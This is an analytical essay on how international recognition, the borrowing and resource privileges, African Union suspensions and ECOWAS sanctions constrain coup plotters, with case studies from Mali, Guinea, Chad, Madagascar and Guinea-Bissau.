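# International anti-coup norms, recognition and sanctions as constraints on coup plotters

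## What plotters need from other states

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a handbook for American officials, counts more than 490 since 1950, including failed attempts. Soldiers at the scene decide the outcome of most coups. But the winners, who usually govern as a junta if they are officers, soon need things that only foreigners can supply, such as credit, buyers for the country's exports, aid, weapons and a seat at the United Nations. Other states can refuse to provide them. Since about 1990, many states have committed in treaties and laws to reject and punish governments that come to power by coup. The expectation that they will do so is known as the anti-coup norm. How much it constrains plotters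 depends on how badly they need foreign support and whether someone will supply it anyway.

Many researchers use the definition of a coup in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They call a coup successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed by this standard, because they held power for only three days. The perpetrators must also come from inside the state. Iran in 1953 counts as a coup despite the CIA's involvement, because Iranians carried out the overthrow. Uganda in 1979 is excluded because the Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours, since governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

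In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers, for example by closing the legislature or cancelling an election. Powell and Thyne also exclude these cases, striking 52 from their list of candidates, because nobody is trying to unseat the executive. The distinction matters for foreign pressure too. When President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in 2021, he already had the country's ambassadors, bank accounts and UN seat. Foreign governments that objected had to take something away from him, which is a bigger step than withholding it from a new leader.

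Recognition means that other states accept a group as the government entitled to act for a country. The country's legal existence does not depend on who governs it. Suspension bars a member state from an international organisation's meetings and decisions without ending its membership. Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel. Targeted sanctions apply to named people or firms, while comprehensive sanctions apply to the whole economy.

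### What the capital does not supply

Troops who hold the palace, the broadcaster and the airport can collect taxes, issue decrees and arrest opponents without foreign permission, but they cannot as easily get access to the state's money abroad. Central banks commonly keep foreign-currency reserves in accounts and securities in other countries, and the institutions that hold them have to decide whose instructions to follow.

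The question of who speaks for the state also arises outside banking. According to Sampford and Palmer's *The Theory of Collective Response*, a government in exile that other states still recognise can sign treaties, dispose of assets abroad, protect its nationals, represent the country in court and possibly consent to foreign troops entering to remove the people who overthrew it. A junta without recognition risks leaving all these powers to its enemies. At the UN, the decision starts with the Credentials Committee, which checks delegations' papers. The UN Charter sets no test of legitimacy for the committee to apply, and the committee has usually accepted whoever was in charge, though Sampford and Palmer, writing in the mid-2000s, counted five refusals. A government that loses its accreditation cannot take part in the General Assembly. It may also lose its immunity in foreign courts and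 its right to sue there, and other states may find it easier to freeze the country's assets.

Aid and arms depend more directly on foreign goodwill. American law, for instance, bars direct assistance to a government after the military deposes a duly elected head of government. Such a cutoff can hurt a poor state that depends on donors for its budget within months, but it may have little effect on an oil exporter with a friendly arms dealer.

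### The borrowing and resource privileges

In *“Assisting” the Global Poor*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2003) argues that the international order rewards coups. He says that any group that controls most of the means of coercion in a country is accepted internationally as its government, however it came to power. That acceptance gives the group two valuable rights. The borrowing privilege lets it borrow in the country's name, and the resource privilege lets it sell the country's natural resources and pass valid title to the buyer.

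Pogge explains the resource privilege by contrasting it with theft. If a gang overpowers the guards of a warehouse and sells the contents to a fence, the fence possesses the goods but does not own them, and the police can take them back. But if a gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyer becomes the owner, and courts and police forces all over the world will protect the purchase. The resource privilege is therefore a legal power to transfer ownership, beyond physical control of the wells, and a junta has it only because other states' courts recognize its sales.

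Nigeria is Pogge's main case. When he wrote, the country produced about two million barrels of oil a day, worth $10–20 billion a year, or a quarter to a half of its GDP. Whoever controlled that revenue could buy enough soldiers and weapons to keep it, and by Pogge's count military strongmen had ruled for 28 of 32 years. He adds that if the elected president of the day, Olusegun Obasanjo, tried to spend the oil money solely on the public, he would give officers a reason to overthrow him, and they could sell the oil the next week. On this view, the privilege corrupts civilian government even when nobody attempts a coup.

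Borrowing has three effects. A ruler can borrow more, and more cheaply, when the whole country has to repay than when he alone does. His democratic successors then inherit the debt, which weakens them, and lenders shut them out of the market if they refuse to pay. Access to credit also gives anyone planning a coup another reason to seize power. Pogge concedes a small opposite effect, since coup leaders sometimes inherit the debts of the democrats they removed.

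Pogge relies on a regression by two Yale economists, Ricky Lam and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that a one per cent increase in the size of the resource sector relative to GDP was associated with a fall of half a percentage point in the probability that a democratic regime survives. That result is consistent with his argument, but also with oil harming democracy for purely domestic reasons. The study took the global rules as given, as Pogge notes, so it could not compare countries whose usurpers had the privilege with countries whose usurpers lacked it. Nigeria is also a weaker example than it first seemed, because it went more than 25 years after 1999 without a successful coup, even though the oil and the privilege both remained. The privileges probably increase what plotters stand to gain from taking power, but they do not determine whether anyone attempts a coup.

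Pogge's proposed remedy shows how much a junta's borrowing and sales depend on rich countries. *Achieving democracy* (Pogge 2001) suggested that fledgling democracies amend their constitutions to bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing in the country's name or selling public property. Lenders and buyers would then deal with a junta at their own risk. But an amendment in, say, Accra would deter a bank in London only if English courts would enforce it, and rich countries gain from the present rule, which gives them a larger, cheaper and more reliable supply of raw materials. Pogge expected them to resist, and hoped that many developing countries acting together might overcome the resistance. *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (Pogge 2006) later expanded the list to four privileges, adding treaties and arms.

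### Recognition before and after 1990

Long before Pogge, diplomats had argued over whether to deal with usurpers, above all in Latin America, and had proposed two opposite rules. Carlos Tobar, a foreign minister of Ecuador, wanted states to refuse recognition automatically to governments that came to power by revolution. The Central American states wrote his doctrine into a treaty in 1907. In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would stop issuing statements of recognition. It would keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them as it saw fit, without judging how a government had taken office, because he considered such judgements, which Mexico had itself faced, an insult to the sovereignty of the country concerned.

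The American lawyer Philip Jessup (1931), in *The Estrada Doctrine*, had some sympathy for this but saw problems with it. Suppose that rebels hold the capital while the old government holds the rest of the country, including the ports. Even if a foreign government avoids the word "recognition", it must still choose which side its ambassador deals with and who receives any payment due to the state. Jessup also thought that revolutionary governments in the small states around the Caribbean had only a slight chance of surviving without recognition, particularly from the United States.

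Forty years later, the American political scientist Cochran (1973), in *The Estrada Doctrine and United States Policy*, was much less impressed by non-recognition. He argued that it had not demonstrably decided whether an unfriendly government lasted, and that in Latin America Washington always gave in eventually, whether or not it had won any concessions. By then Washington had largely stopped withholding recognition. Cochran counted ten irregular changes of government in six Latin American states between 1968 and early 1972. Each time, the State Department announced that relations were continuing and that the question of recognition did not arise. Neither Jessup nor Cochran offered a systematic comparison, and they may disagree partly because they wrote in different periods, since a government that Washington shunned in the 1930s had few other places to turn.

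This was normal practice during the Cold War, well beyond Latin America. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) says that because of the superpowers' rivalry, control of the capital was enough to win acceptance. The international lawyer d'Aspremont (2010) points out in *Responsibility for Coups d'État in International Law* that each bloc sometimes found coups a convenient way to replace governments aligned with the other. Cochran expected the Estrada approach to spread across the hemisphere.

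After the Cold War, practice reversed. Democratic states began to routinely condemn coups against elected governments, and often to cut diplomatic ties or impose economic sanctions, while regional organisations wrote penalties into their rules. In *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, Tansey (2017) identifies two demands that went further than Tobar's, that outside actors should help return ousted leaders to power and that they should keep coup leaders out of politics afterwards. Tansey concludes that practice fell short of both. One weakness was visible early: d'Aspremont found that condemnation generally softened once coup leaders promised elections.

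D'Aspremont thinks it reasonable to say that overthrowing an elected government breaks international law, yet no state is responsible for the breach, because the plotters were not acting for any state when they committed it. When he wrote, international criminal law did not treat a coup as a crime in itself either. Foreign governments therefore punish coups mostly by withholding benefits, and each decides for itself whether to do so.

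### Three effects of outside pressure

Arguments about whether such pressure works often confuse three different functions. One is deterrence: officers who expect isolation may never attempt a coup. Sampford and Palmer suggest that if most states credibly threatened to deny a usurper the benefits of membership in the international community, those states might never have to carry out the threat. This kind of success is hard to measure because datasets don't include coups that nobody attempted.

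Foreign reactions may matter in a different way once a coup is under way, when most soldiers and officials have not yet picked a side. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which everyone wants to do what everyone else is doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two more familiar views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. In Singh's account, the outcome depends on what people expect others to do. A colonel in a provincial barracks can hardly tell who is winning, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that guessing wrong is extremely dangerous. If neighbouring states quickly and unitedly refused to deal with the plotters, that might sway the colonel's guess, but it is unclear how much weight a foreign communiqué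 would carry in the barracks against the plotters' own broadcasts.

Benin in 2025 shows how quickly this phase can pass. Soldiers tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon, but he escaped capture and loyal forces kept control of the key institutions. Nigeria bombed the putschists' positions at Talon's request, the West African bloc ECOWAS readied troops, and France supplied intelligence. The attempt collapsed within hours. It is hard to credit diplomacy with this result, because the putschists faced military force, a much more pressing threat than being denied recognition.

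If the junta survives those hours, outsiders who want to remove it must turn to compellence, which means forcing someone to undo or change what they have done. This is usually the hardest of the three. The officers now control the treasury and the army, and, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, they often face prison or death if they step down. Freezing their personal assets gives little leverage if they hold none in the international financial system, as is usual in coup-prone countries. Haiti's junta, which overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, withstood three years of pressure and left only when American-led forces were about to land and negotiators had offered amnesty and exile. Such an offer may be the quickest way to get a junta out, but it can also weaken deterrence by leading future plotters to expect a comfortable life even if they are forced from power.

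### A simple model of the decision

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep these effects apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that plotters act if

p(B − qc) − (1 − p)L > 0

where p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B the prize, q the chance that other states punish a successful coup, c the cost of that punishment to the new rulers, and L the loss if the coup fails. B here is the prize with the borrowing and resource privileges intact, and their withdrawal counts as part of c.

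Take p = 0.5, which is near the historical record. *Revisiting Coup Contagion* counts 214 attempts in Africa since 1960, of which 106 succeeded, and *Coups and regimes* gives a worldwide success rate of about half since 1950. These figures cover only coups that were attempted. Plotters mostly dropped plots that looked hopeless, so the average plot probably had a lower chance of success. Let B = 100 and L = 60, where L represents prison, exile or death. Without foreign punishment, the coup is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the plotters go ahead. Now suppose other states punish a successful coup with probability q = 0.8 and the penalty is c = 50. The expected penalty qc is 40, the value falls to 30 − 30 = 0, and the coup is no longer worth attempting. If a patron, meaning a foreign state willing to give the new rulers money, arms, guards or diplomatic cover, halves c to 25, the value rises to 10 and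 the coup is worth attempting again. Inconsistent punishment has the same effect. If c stays at 50 but other states punish only 40 per cent of the time, the value is also 10.

The expected penalty qc is multiplied by p, the probability that the coup succeeds, so the international penalty falls mainly on successful coups. A plotter who fails faces execution or prison at home, and it no longer matters to him whether the World Bank would have lent to his government. Foreign punishment therefore complements domestic punishment, but it is a weak deterrent to plots that are likely to succeed. If p rises to 0.7, the same expected penalty of 40 leaves the coup worth 24, and the penalty would have to rise to about 74 to bring that value back to zero.

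Pressure in the first hours instead lowers p, the plotters' chance of success. Even with no punishment afterwards, the coup stops being worthwhile once p drops to 0.375. So if plotters expect foreign governments to sway enough wavering colonels to reduce p from 0.5 to 0.375, that deters them as much as the whole expected penalty of 40. Compellence affects plotters' decisions only if they foresee it, as a larger c or a shorter stay in power.

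The model's weakest assumption is probably that doing nothing is worth zero. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the recent firing or sidelining of senior officers among the warning signs of a coup, and an officer who thinks he is next expects to lose by staying loyal. If staying loyal is worth −10 to him, he would prefer a coup worth 0, and the expected penalty needed to stop him rises from 40 to 60.

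## African Union rules and suspensions

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has written more law against coups than any other regional body. Okafor and Nwajiaku (2025), in *Between Robust Norms and Centrifugal Realities*, rate its rules as far more robust than those of any other region but rate its enforcement much lower. The AU's legal term is "unconstitutional change of government", which covers coups and certain other unlawful ways of taking or keeping power. The usual penalty is suspension, which removes a junta from its place in African diplomacy but does not affect its borrowing and resource privileges.

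### The rules, from Lomé to Ezulwini

For most of its existence the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), regarded the way a government came to power as that country's own affair. It broke with this in 1997 by condemning a coup in Sierra Leone. Three years later, at a summit in Lomé, Togo, the OAU (2000) adopted a general rule. The Lomé Declaration lists four unconstitutional changes of government:

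- a military coup against a democratically elected government;
- intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
- its replacement by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election.

According to Odinkalu (2025), in *A ruler's shield?*, the subcommittee that prepared the list had also proposed including election rigging, manipulating the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government, and failing to call elections when a term ends. The heads of state left all of these out and resolved, in the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, to "restrict the definition" to the four acts.

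A declaration does not normally bind states, but two treaties gave the Lomé Declaration legal force. Article 30 of the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, provides that governments that come to power unconstitutionally "shall not be allowed to participate in the activities of the Union". A 2002 protocol created the Peace and Security Council, a group of 15 member states that decides how the AU responds to conflicts and coups, and directed it to impose sanctions as the declaration provides. Serugo and Kahombo argue in *Taking Stock of African Union's Sanctions against Unconstitutional Change of Government* that such references turned the declaration into binding law.

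The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007 and in force since 2012, added a fifth act to the list: any change to the constitution or the laws that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. Article 25(4) targets coup leaders personally. Perpetrators "shall not be allowed to participate in elections held to restore the democratic order", nor may they "hold any position of responsibility in political institutions of their State". The second ban has no time limit, so read literally it also prevents them from sitting out one election and standing in the next. Article 25 also allows for trials, punitive economic measures, and sanctions on any member state that instigated or supported the takeover. By Okafor and Nwajiaku's count, only 34 of the 55 members had ratified the Charter by late 2025.

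While the Charter was still waiting for ratifications, the Peace and Security Council held a retreat at Ezulwini in Swaziland, now Eswatini, where the African Union (2009) drew up a framework for making sanctions work. The Ezulwini Framework repeated the ban on coup leaders standing for election. It also proposed cutting the time a junta gets to restore constitutional order from six months to three, and applying graduated sanctions from the moment of the coup. The heads of state were more cautious, and the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2010) only "takes note" of the retreat's conclusions. But the same decision imposes the election ban itself and doesn't limit it to states that have ratified the Charter, so a junta can't easily escape the ban on the grounds that its country never ratified.

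All these texts protect a "democratically elected" government from coups, but it is unclear whether they protect any other kind. Okafor and Nwajiaku ask whether a coup against a government that itself came from a coup counts as a violation. In practice the AU condemns these coups too. Niger was under suspension for General Abdourahamane Tiani's 2023 coup against the elected president when soldiers mutinied against Tiani in August 2026. New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reported that the head of the AU Commission responded by condemning any attempt to seize power by force.

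### From condemnation to readmission

The AU usually responds to a coup first by publicly condemning it, often within hours. On the day of the failed coup in Benin in December 2025, the African Union (2025) told the soldiers to return to barracks and reaffirmed its support for President Talon. The head of the AU Commission sometimes warns against a coup before one is attempted. In October 2026 he warned against a seizure of power in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to New Vision's *AU warns against seizure of power by force* (2026).

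If the coup succeeds, the Peace and Security Council meets and suspends the state. The Charter requires suspension once diplomacy has failed, but the Council rarely waits that long. It suspended Guinea five days after the September 2021 coup and Guinea-Bissau two days after the November 2025 coup.

Under the Lomé Declaration, a suspended government loses its seat in meetings of heads of state and ministers, and in the body that handles conflicts. More recent suspensions extend to all AU activities. The country remains a member, so it must still pay its budget contributions and respect human rights. Suspension by itself does not affect its loans, exports, embassies or seat at the United Nations. The 2010 decision tried to widen the effect by asking the UN to refuse accreditation to such governments and instructing Africa's regional blocs not to admit them. Neither has happened consistently,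 and Mali's military government has continued to address the UN General Assembly.

The Lomé Declaration then gives the junta up to six months to restore constitutional order. Meanwhile, AU officials are supposed to establish what the officers intend and put "discreet moral pressure" on them. If the junta still refuses, the AU should impose limited sanctions, such as visa bans, fewer government contacts and trade restrictions, while taking care to spare ordinary citizens. In practice, the AU has mostly negotiated election timetables instead, and the heavy economic sanctions on Mali and Niger came from the West African bloc ECOWAS. The AU has also been slow to build its own system for sanctions. The OAU agreed on a five-member sanctions subcommittee in 2000, and the Peace and Security Council decided to establish one in 2009. Yet in 2025 the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a South African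 research organisation, still described the subcommittee as new and short of capacity in *Dealing with coup transitions competently and with consistency*.

The AU stays in contact with the junta during a suspension, as the Charter requires. Since April 2023 the Peace and Security Council has held informal talks in Addis Ababa with the ambassadors of suspended states, with the 18th round in February 2026. ISS's *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* finds that diplomats on both sides value the frankness of these meetings, and that suspended governments had long complained of not being heard. But the talks have not changed the juntas' behaviour. Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had scheduled with the AU, and some governments refused to let AU officials into the country. ISS attributes this to the lack of any coercion behind the talks, and notes that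 mediators in Niger in 2010 and Burkina Faso in 2015 could combine dialogue with a military threat.

The rules are vaguest on readmission. The African Union Charter requires the Council to lift sanctions once "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", but does not define "resolved". An election has usually been enough for readmission, even when the coup leader stood and won, as in Gabon and Guinea.

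### The record since 2020

Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d'état continues to surge*, count eleven coups in nine African states between 2020 and December 2025. They work at Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the AU's Peace and Security Council. By their count, the AU suspended eight of the nine states, and seven were still suspended when they wrote. The AU readmitted Guinea the following month, leaving six suspended. It appears not to have suspended or readmitted any other state between then and early December 2026.

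| State | Coup | AU suspension | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 | August 2020 | Readmitted October 2020 under a civilian-led transition |
| Chad | April 2021 | None | Transitional leader won the election of May 2024 |
| Mali | May 2021 | June 2021 | Suspended |
| Guinea | 5 September 2021 | 10 September 2021 | Readmitted January 2026, after the coup leader's election |
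| Sudan | October 2021 | October 2021 | Suspended; civil war since April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | January 2022 | Suspended |
| Burkina Faso | September 2022 | Already in force | Suspended |
| Niger | July 2023 | August 2023 | Suspended |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | August 2023 | Readmitted 30 April 2025, after the coup leader's election |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | October 2025 | Suspended |
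| Guinea-Bissau | 26 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | Suspended |

The AU readmitted Mali too early the first time. It accepted a government with a civilian president, but the vice-president was Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the coup. Within nine months of that coup, Goïta arrested the president and the prime minister and took power himself.

Suspension has also become less absolute than the table suggests. In August 2026 a delegation from the Peace and Security Council visited Sudan's military ruler, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, at his palace in Khartoum, according to *TSC President Meets African Peace and Security Council Delegation* (2026), a Sudanese state news report carried by allAfrica. The AU can hardly mediate in a civil war without talking to one of the two armies, but such a visit also gives Burhan some of the standing that suspension is supposed to deny him.

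Transitions, the periods between a coup and the return to constitutional rule, seem to have become much longer. In *From coup to campaign trail*, the South African columnist Zhuwakinyu (2025) counts 12 regimes that seized power between July 2000 and December 2018 and lasted a combined 114 months, an average of 9.5 months each. Since 2020, Gabon has taken about 20 months from coup to election, Chad 37 and Guinea nearly 52, an average of about three years. This average is too low because it omits transitions that have not ended. Mali's juntas have been in power for more than six years, apart from the months of nominally civilian rule.

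The earlier figure may be too low, however. Madagascar's transition alone, from the 2009 power seizure to an election in late 2013, would account for about half of the 114 months. The count probably either omits that case, perhaps because the man who took power was a civilian, or measures something narrower than the whole transition. The increase is probably real, but it may be smaller than the rise from nine and a half months to three years suggests.

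### Four awkward cases

In November 2017, Zimbabwe's army took over the state broadcaster, confined President Robert Mugabe to his home and insisted on television that this was not a coup. The ruling party dismissed Mugabe as its leader, parliament began impeachment proceedings, and he resigned. Emmerson Mnangagwa, the vice-president he had recently fired, replaced him. The AU's chairman at the time, Guinea's president Alpha Condé, had at first said the events looked like a coup, but after Mugabe resigned, the AU welcomed his decision and did not suspend Zimbabwe.

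A president's resignation does not normally prevent the AU from suspending a country after a coup. Mali's president also resigned in 2020, on television, after soldiers had detained him, and the AU still suspended Mali. The AU may have treated Zimbabwe differently because the generals there handed the presidency to a civilian from the ruling party, with the consent of the party and parliament, while the officers in Mali announced a junta.

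That explanation fails for Chad. When President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, the constitution called for the speaker of parliament to take over. Instead, a military council suspended the constitution and installed Déby's son Mahamat, a general. According to Dersso and Shewadeg, the AU's Peace and Security Council gave Chad "exceptional treatment" because of its role in fighting jihadists. The AU did not base its decision not to suspend Chad on the argument that this was not strictly a coup because nobody had removed a sitting president. The Peace and Security Council ruled that members of the military council could not stand in the next election, but did nothing when Mahamat Déby stood in 2024 and won. Dersso and Shewadeg see this as the beginning of a moral hazard, in which officers who expect leniency are more willing to attempt a coup.

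The AU was stricter with Madagascar in October 2025, although that takeover had more legal cover. After weeks of youth protests, an elite army unit sided with the demonstrators and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and transferred power to Colonel Michael Randrianirina. The AU still suspended Madagascar, while the regional bloc, the Southern African Development Community, declined to. Saeed and Weldemariam argue in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that this split is evidence that the AU's basic distinction between constitutional and unconstitutional change is breaking down.

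That seems too strong. A court order that ratifies what soldiers have already done is weak evidence of legality. Under the AU's guidance in its *Africa Governance Report 2024*, which Odinkalu summarises, a civilian uprising that makes a government resign is not a violation, but it becomes one if the military takes up the protesters' demand and forces the leader out. Madagascar looks much more like the second case, so if anything, the AU misjudged Zimbabwe.

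Rajoelina himself had come to power unconstitutionally in 2009. African pressure kept him out of the 2013 election, but he won the presidency in 2018. *Electoral Legitimisation of Military Coups in Gabon and Guinea* (Happi, 2026) cites his exclusion in 2013 as proof that the AU can enforce the ban on coup leaders. In 2014, however, the AU accepted the election of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who had led Egypt's coup.

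In Guinea-Bissau, it was hard to tell whether the president had been overthrown or had staged the coup himself. The country voted on a Sunday in November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. Soldiers seized power that Wednesday. McMakin (2025) reported in *African Union suspends Guinea-Bissau after military coup* that they installed a former army chief and declared a one-year transition. Embaló left for Senegal on a flight that the Senegalese government had chartered. Dersso and Shewadeg state as fact that he orchestrated the coup to avoid losing the election. Their article offers no evidence for this, though the timing fits.

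If they are right, this was closer to a self-coup, or to the refusal to hand over power that the Lomé Declaration also lists. The AU would have suspended the country either way, but the right remedy would differ. After an ordinary coup, the obvious demand is to reinstate the president. Here it might have been to publish the results and swear in the winner. The AU demanded that the country restore "constitutional order", which could mean either of these.

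### Why stolen elections cost less than coups

The AU has occasionally punished an incumbent. It suspended Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, when President Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office after losing an election. But it appears never to have suspended a state for removing a presidential term limit, although the fifth act that the Charter prohibits seems to cover some of these cases.

The AU's rules can produce lopsided results, as they did in Niger. President Mamadou Tandja extended his own mandate in 2009, and *AU Summit Approves Tougher Anti-Coup Measures* (Heinlein, 2010) reports that loopholes in the rules left the AU powerless to respond. Soldiers overthrew Tandja about two weeks after the AU summit. *A Club of Incumbents?* (Omorogbe) records that the AU refused to recognise the new government.

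This is partly explained by the wording of the Lomé rule, which an incumbent violates only if he loses a free and fair election and then stays in office. An incumbent who falsifies the count never officially loses, so he doesn't violate it. Okafor and Nwajiaku add that such leaders often get a domestic court to certify the result, which puts the procedure in order on paper, and the AU's definition is based on procedure.

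The other part of the explanation is that the AU's highest body consists of sitting heads of state, and Omorogbe's title calls it a club of incumbents. All of them have reason to fear coups, but many could benefit from constitutions that are easy to change. Odinkalu cites a count by the researchers Siegle and Cook, who found that incumbents in 18 African states lifted or altered term limits 24 times between 2002 and 2020. A president who votes to suspend a colleague for doing so may later face the same penalty. The strongest states also tend to escape punishment, according to Okafor and Nwajiaku, who observe that neither the AU nor ECOWAS responded meaningfully when Côte d'Ivoire's president won a third term in 2020.

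There is nonetheless a reasonable case for treating coups more harshly. The date of a coup is known, and it is usually obvious who carried it out. To punish rigging, the AU would have to decide who really won, often against the ruling of the country's own courts and with only a few observers on the ground. Constitutional changes are also hard to judge, since voters sometimes approve them. The available counts suggest there is much room for disagreement. Siegle and Cook count 24 changes to term limits, while *Africa's power grabs are rising*, an article by two researchers in The African Mirror, counts only six cases of constitutional manipulation between 2001 and 2022, alongside 20 coups. And if the AU tolerated coups against presidents who had cheated, any officer could justify a coup by claiming that his president had cheated.

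Odinkalu replies that the rule against coups was only one part of a bargain. In the early 1990s African governments also committed themselves to credible elections and term limits, and by the mid-1990s 33 states had written such limits into their constitutions. In his view, protection from overthrow depends on keeping those two commitments. When the AU enforces only the rule against coups, it shields rulers who have closed every lawful way of removing them.

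Failing to punish leaders who rig elections or break term limits may also help coup plotters. A study described in allAfrica's *Coups in Africa* found that voters in Mali, Guinea and Gabon widely believed their leaders had done one or the other, and that the resulting anger gave officers some popular support when they seized power. Guinea's deposed president, Alpha Condé, who had spoken up about Zimbabwe, had won a third term in 2020 after a referendum that reset his term limit. Three cases can't show that punishing Condé in 2020 would have prevented the 2021 coup, but it would have deprived the officers of their best argument.

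The defence of the AU's practice is much stronger for rigged elections than for term limits, because anyone can see that a president has changed the constitution and is running again without having to reconstruct a secret count. Judges can assess this too, though slowly. In November 2021 the East African Court of Justice ruled on appeal that a Burundian court had violated the East African Community's treaty by allowing President Pierre Nkurunziza a third term. He had won that term in 2015 and died in June 2020, shortly before it was due to end.

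## ECOWAS sanctions and the exit of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger

Coup leaders in West Africa also face pressure from neighbouring states through the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which was founded in 1975 to promote trade and had 15 members until January 2025. Its heads of state can close a member's borders, stop trade with it and send in troops, usually from Nigeria or Senegal. The African Union rarely attempts these measures. Border closures greatly affect Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger because all three are landlocked.

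ECOWAS leaders can stop a government from using its own money. Eight of the original 15 members, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, also belong to the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU) and share a currency, the CFA franc. A single central bank, the BCEAO, issues the currency and holds each government's main account. The BCEAO has its headquarters in Dakar, so officers who seize Bamako or Niamey don't gain control of the central bank, as they would in most countries.

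The main legal text is ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001). Article 1 commits members to "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means", which is broad enough to cover an incumbent who refuses to leave office. The penalties in Article 45 are much milder than this suggests. ECOWAS may refuse to support the country's candidates for international posts or hold meetings there, or it may suspend the country from decision-making bodies. For anything stronger, the article refers to a 1999 protocol on conflict and peacekeeping, which Okafor and Nwajiaku read as allowing ECOWAS to restore an ousted government by force. Article 45 does not mention embargoes or asset freezes, but the heads of state have imposed both.

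### Mali, January to July 2022

After the August 2020 coup, Mali's junta agreed with ECOWAS on an 18-month transition, with elections due by 27 February 2022. Colonel Assimi Goïta's second coup, in May 2021, put this timetable in doubt. In November ECOWAS froze the assets of the transition's leaders and some of their relatives and banned them from travelling. The junta responded on 31 December by proposing to hold the presidential election at the end of 2026. When the ECOWAS mediator, former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, visited Bamako a few days later, the junta offered the end of 2025 instead.

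The region's leaders met in Accra on 9 January 2022 and called the new date "totally unacceptable" in ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022). They recalled their ambassadors, closed their land and air borders with Mali and halted trade and financial transactions. They also froze the assets that the Malian state and its companies held in central and commercial banks, and cut the country off from the regional development banks. The trade ban exempted food, medical supplies, fuel and electricity. WAEMU adopted parallel sanctions, and ECOWAS activated its standby force in case it was needed.

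The asset freeze caught less money than it might have. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Mali 2023 Article IV Consultation* (2023), Mali's government moved almost all its deposits from the regional central bank (BCEAO) to public banks just before the sanctions. It then held about 7 per cent of GDP in those banks, which continued to cooperate with it. This helped the government keep paying wages, including those of soldiers.

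Paying creditors was harder because the sanctions cut Mali off from the regional payments system. Afronomicslaw's *Mali Defaults on Bond Payments amid Regional Sanctions* (2022) records the first missed payment, 15.6 billion CFA francs ($26.6 million) on treasury bonds that matured in January. By late March, missed payments totalled about $180 million, according to Reuters' *West African court orders lifting of some sanctions against Mali*. Credendo, a Belgian credit insurer, later estimated $300 million in missed interest and principal. The IMF's figure is higher, about 3 per cent of GDP by June, but it includes unpaid suppliers, and only about a sixth of it was owed to external creditors. The IMF was paid on time because it could debit an account Mali holds with it.

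Reuters reported that on 24 March WAEMU's court ordered the union to suspend its sanctions until the judges gave a full ruling. But Mali remained cut off from the regional financial market until July.

Under the sanctions, Mali's imports fell by 20 per cent in the first half of 2022, but its exports fell by only 6 per cent, because gold makes up about four-fifths of them and most of it leaves by air for buyers outside ECOWAS. Traders also rerouted goods through Mauritania, which is not a member, and through Guinea. Guinea was a member, but African Business' *ECOWAS slaps sanctions on Mali* (2022) reported that its junta refused to apply the sanctions. Mali retaliated by restricting exports of meat and livestock, which pushed up meat prices in neighbouring countries. Government revenue fell about 17 per cent below its usual level, and the junta protected wages and security spending by cutting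 investment.

The effect on prices is harder to isolate, because Russia invaded Ukraine less than seven weeks after the sanctions began. Inflation averaged 10 per cent in 2022, up from 3.8 per cent the year before, and peaked at almost 15 per cent around the middle of the year. IMF staff mainly blame the war, which raised world food and fuel prices, and say the sanctions made matters worse, but they don't estimate how much each contributed. Mali bought roughly a third of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine. Some of the increase certainly predated the war. In early February, a Bamako wholesaler quoted in Africanews' *In sanctions hit Mali coast of living rises* (2022) already distinguished worldwide inflation from a separate, internal rise in prices.

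Credendo's description of the sanctions' economic impact as devastating is hard to reconcile with Mali's growth of 3.7 per cent in 2022, slightly faster than in 2021, although the annual figure includes a rebound after July and strong gold production. Extreme poverty rose from 42 per cent of the population in 2019 to an estimated 50 per cent in 2022, but those years also included a pandemic, two coups and a worsening insurgency.

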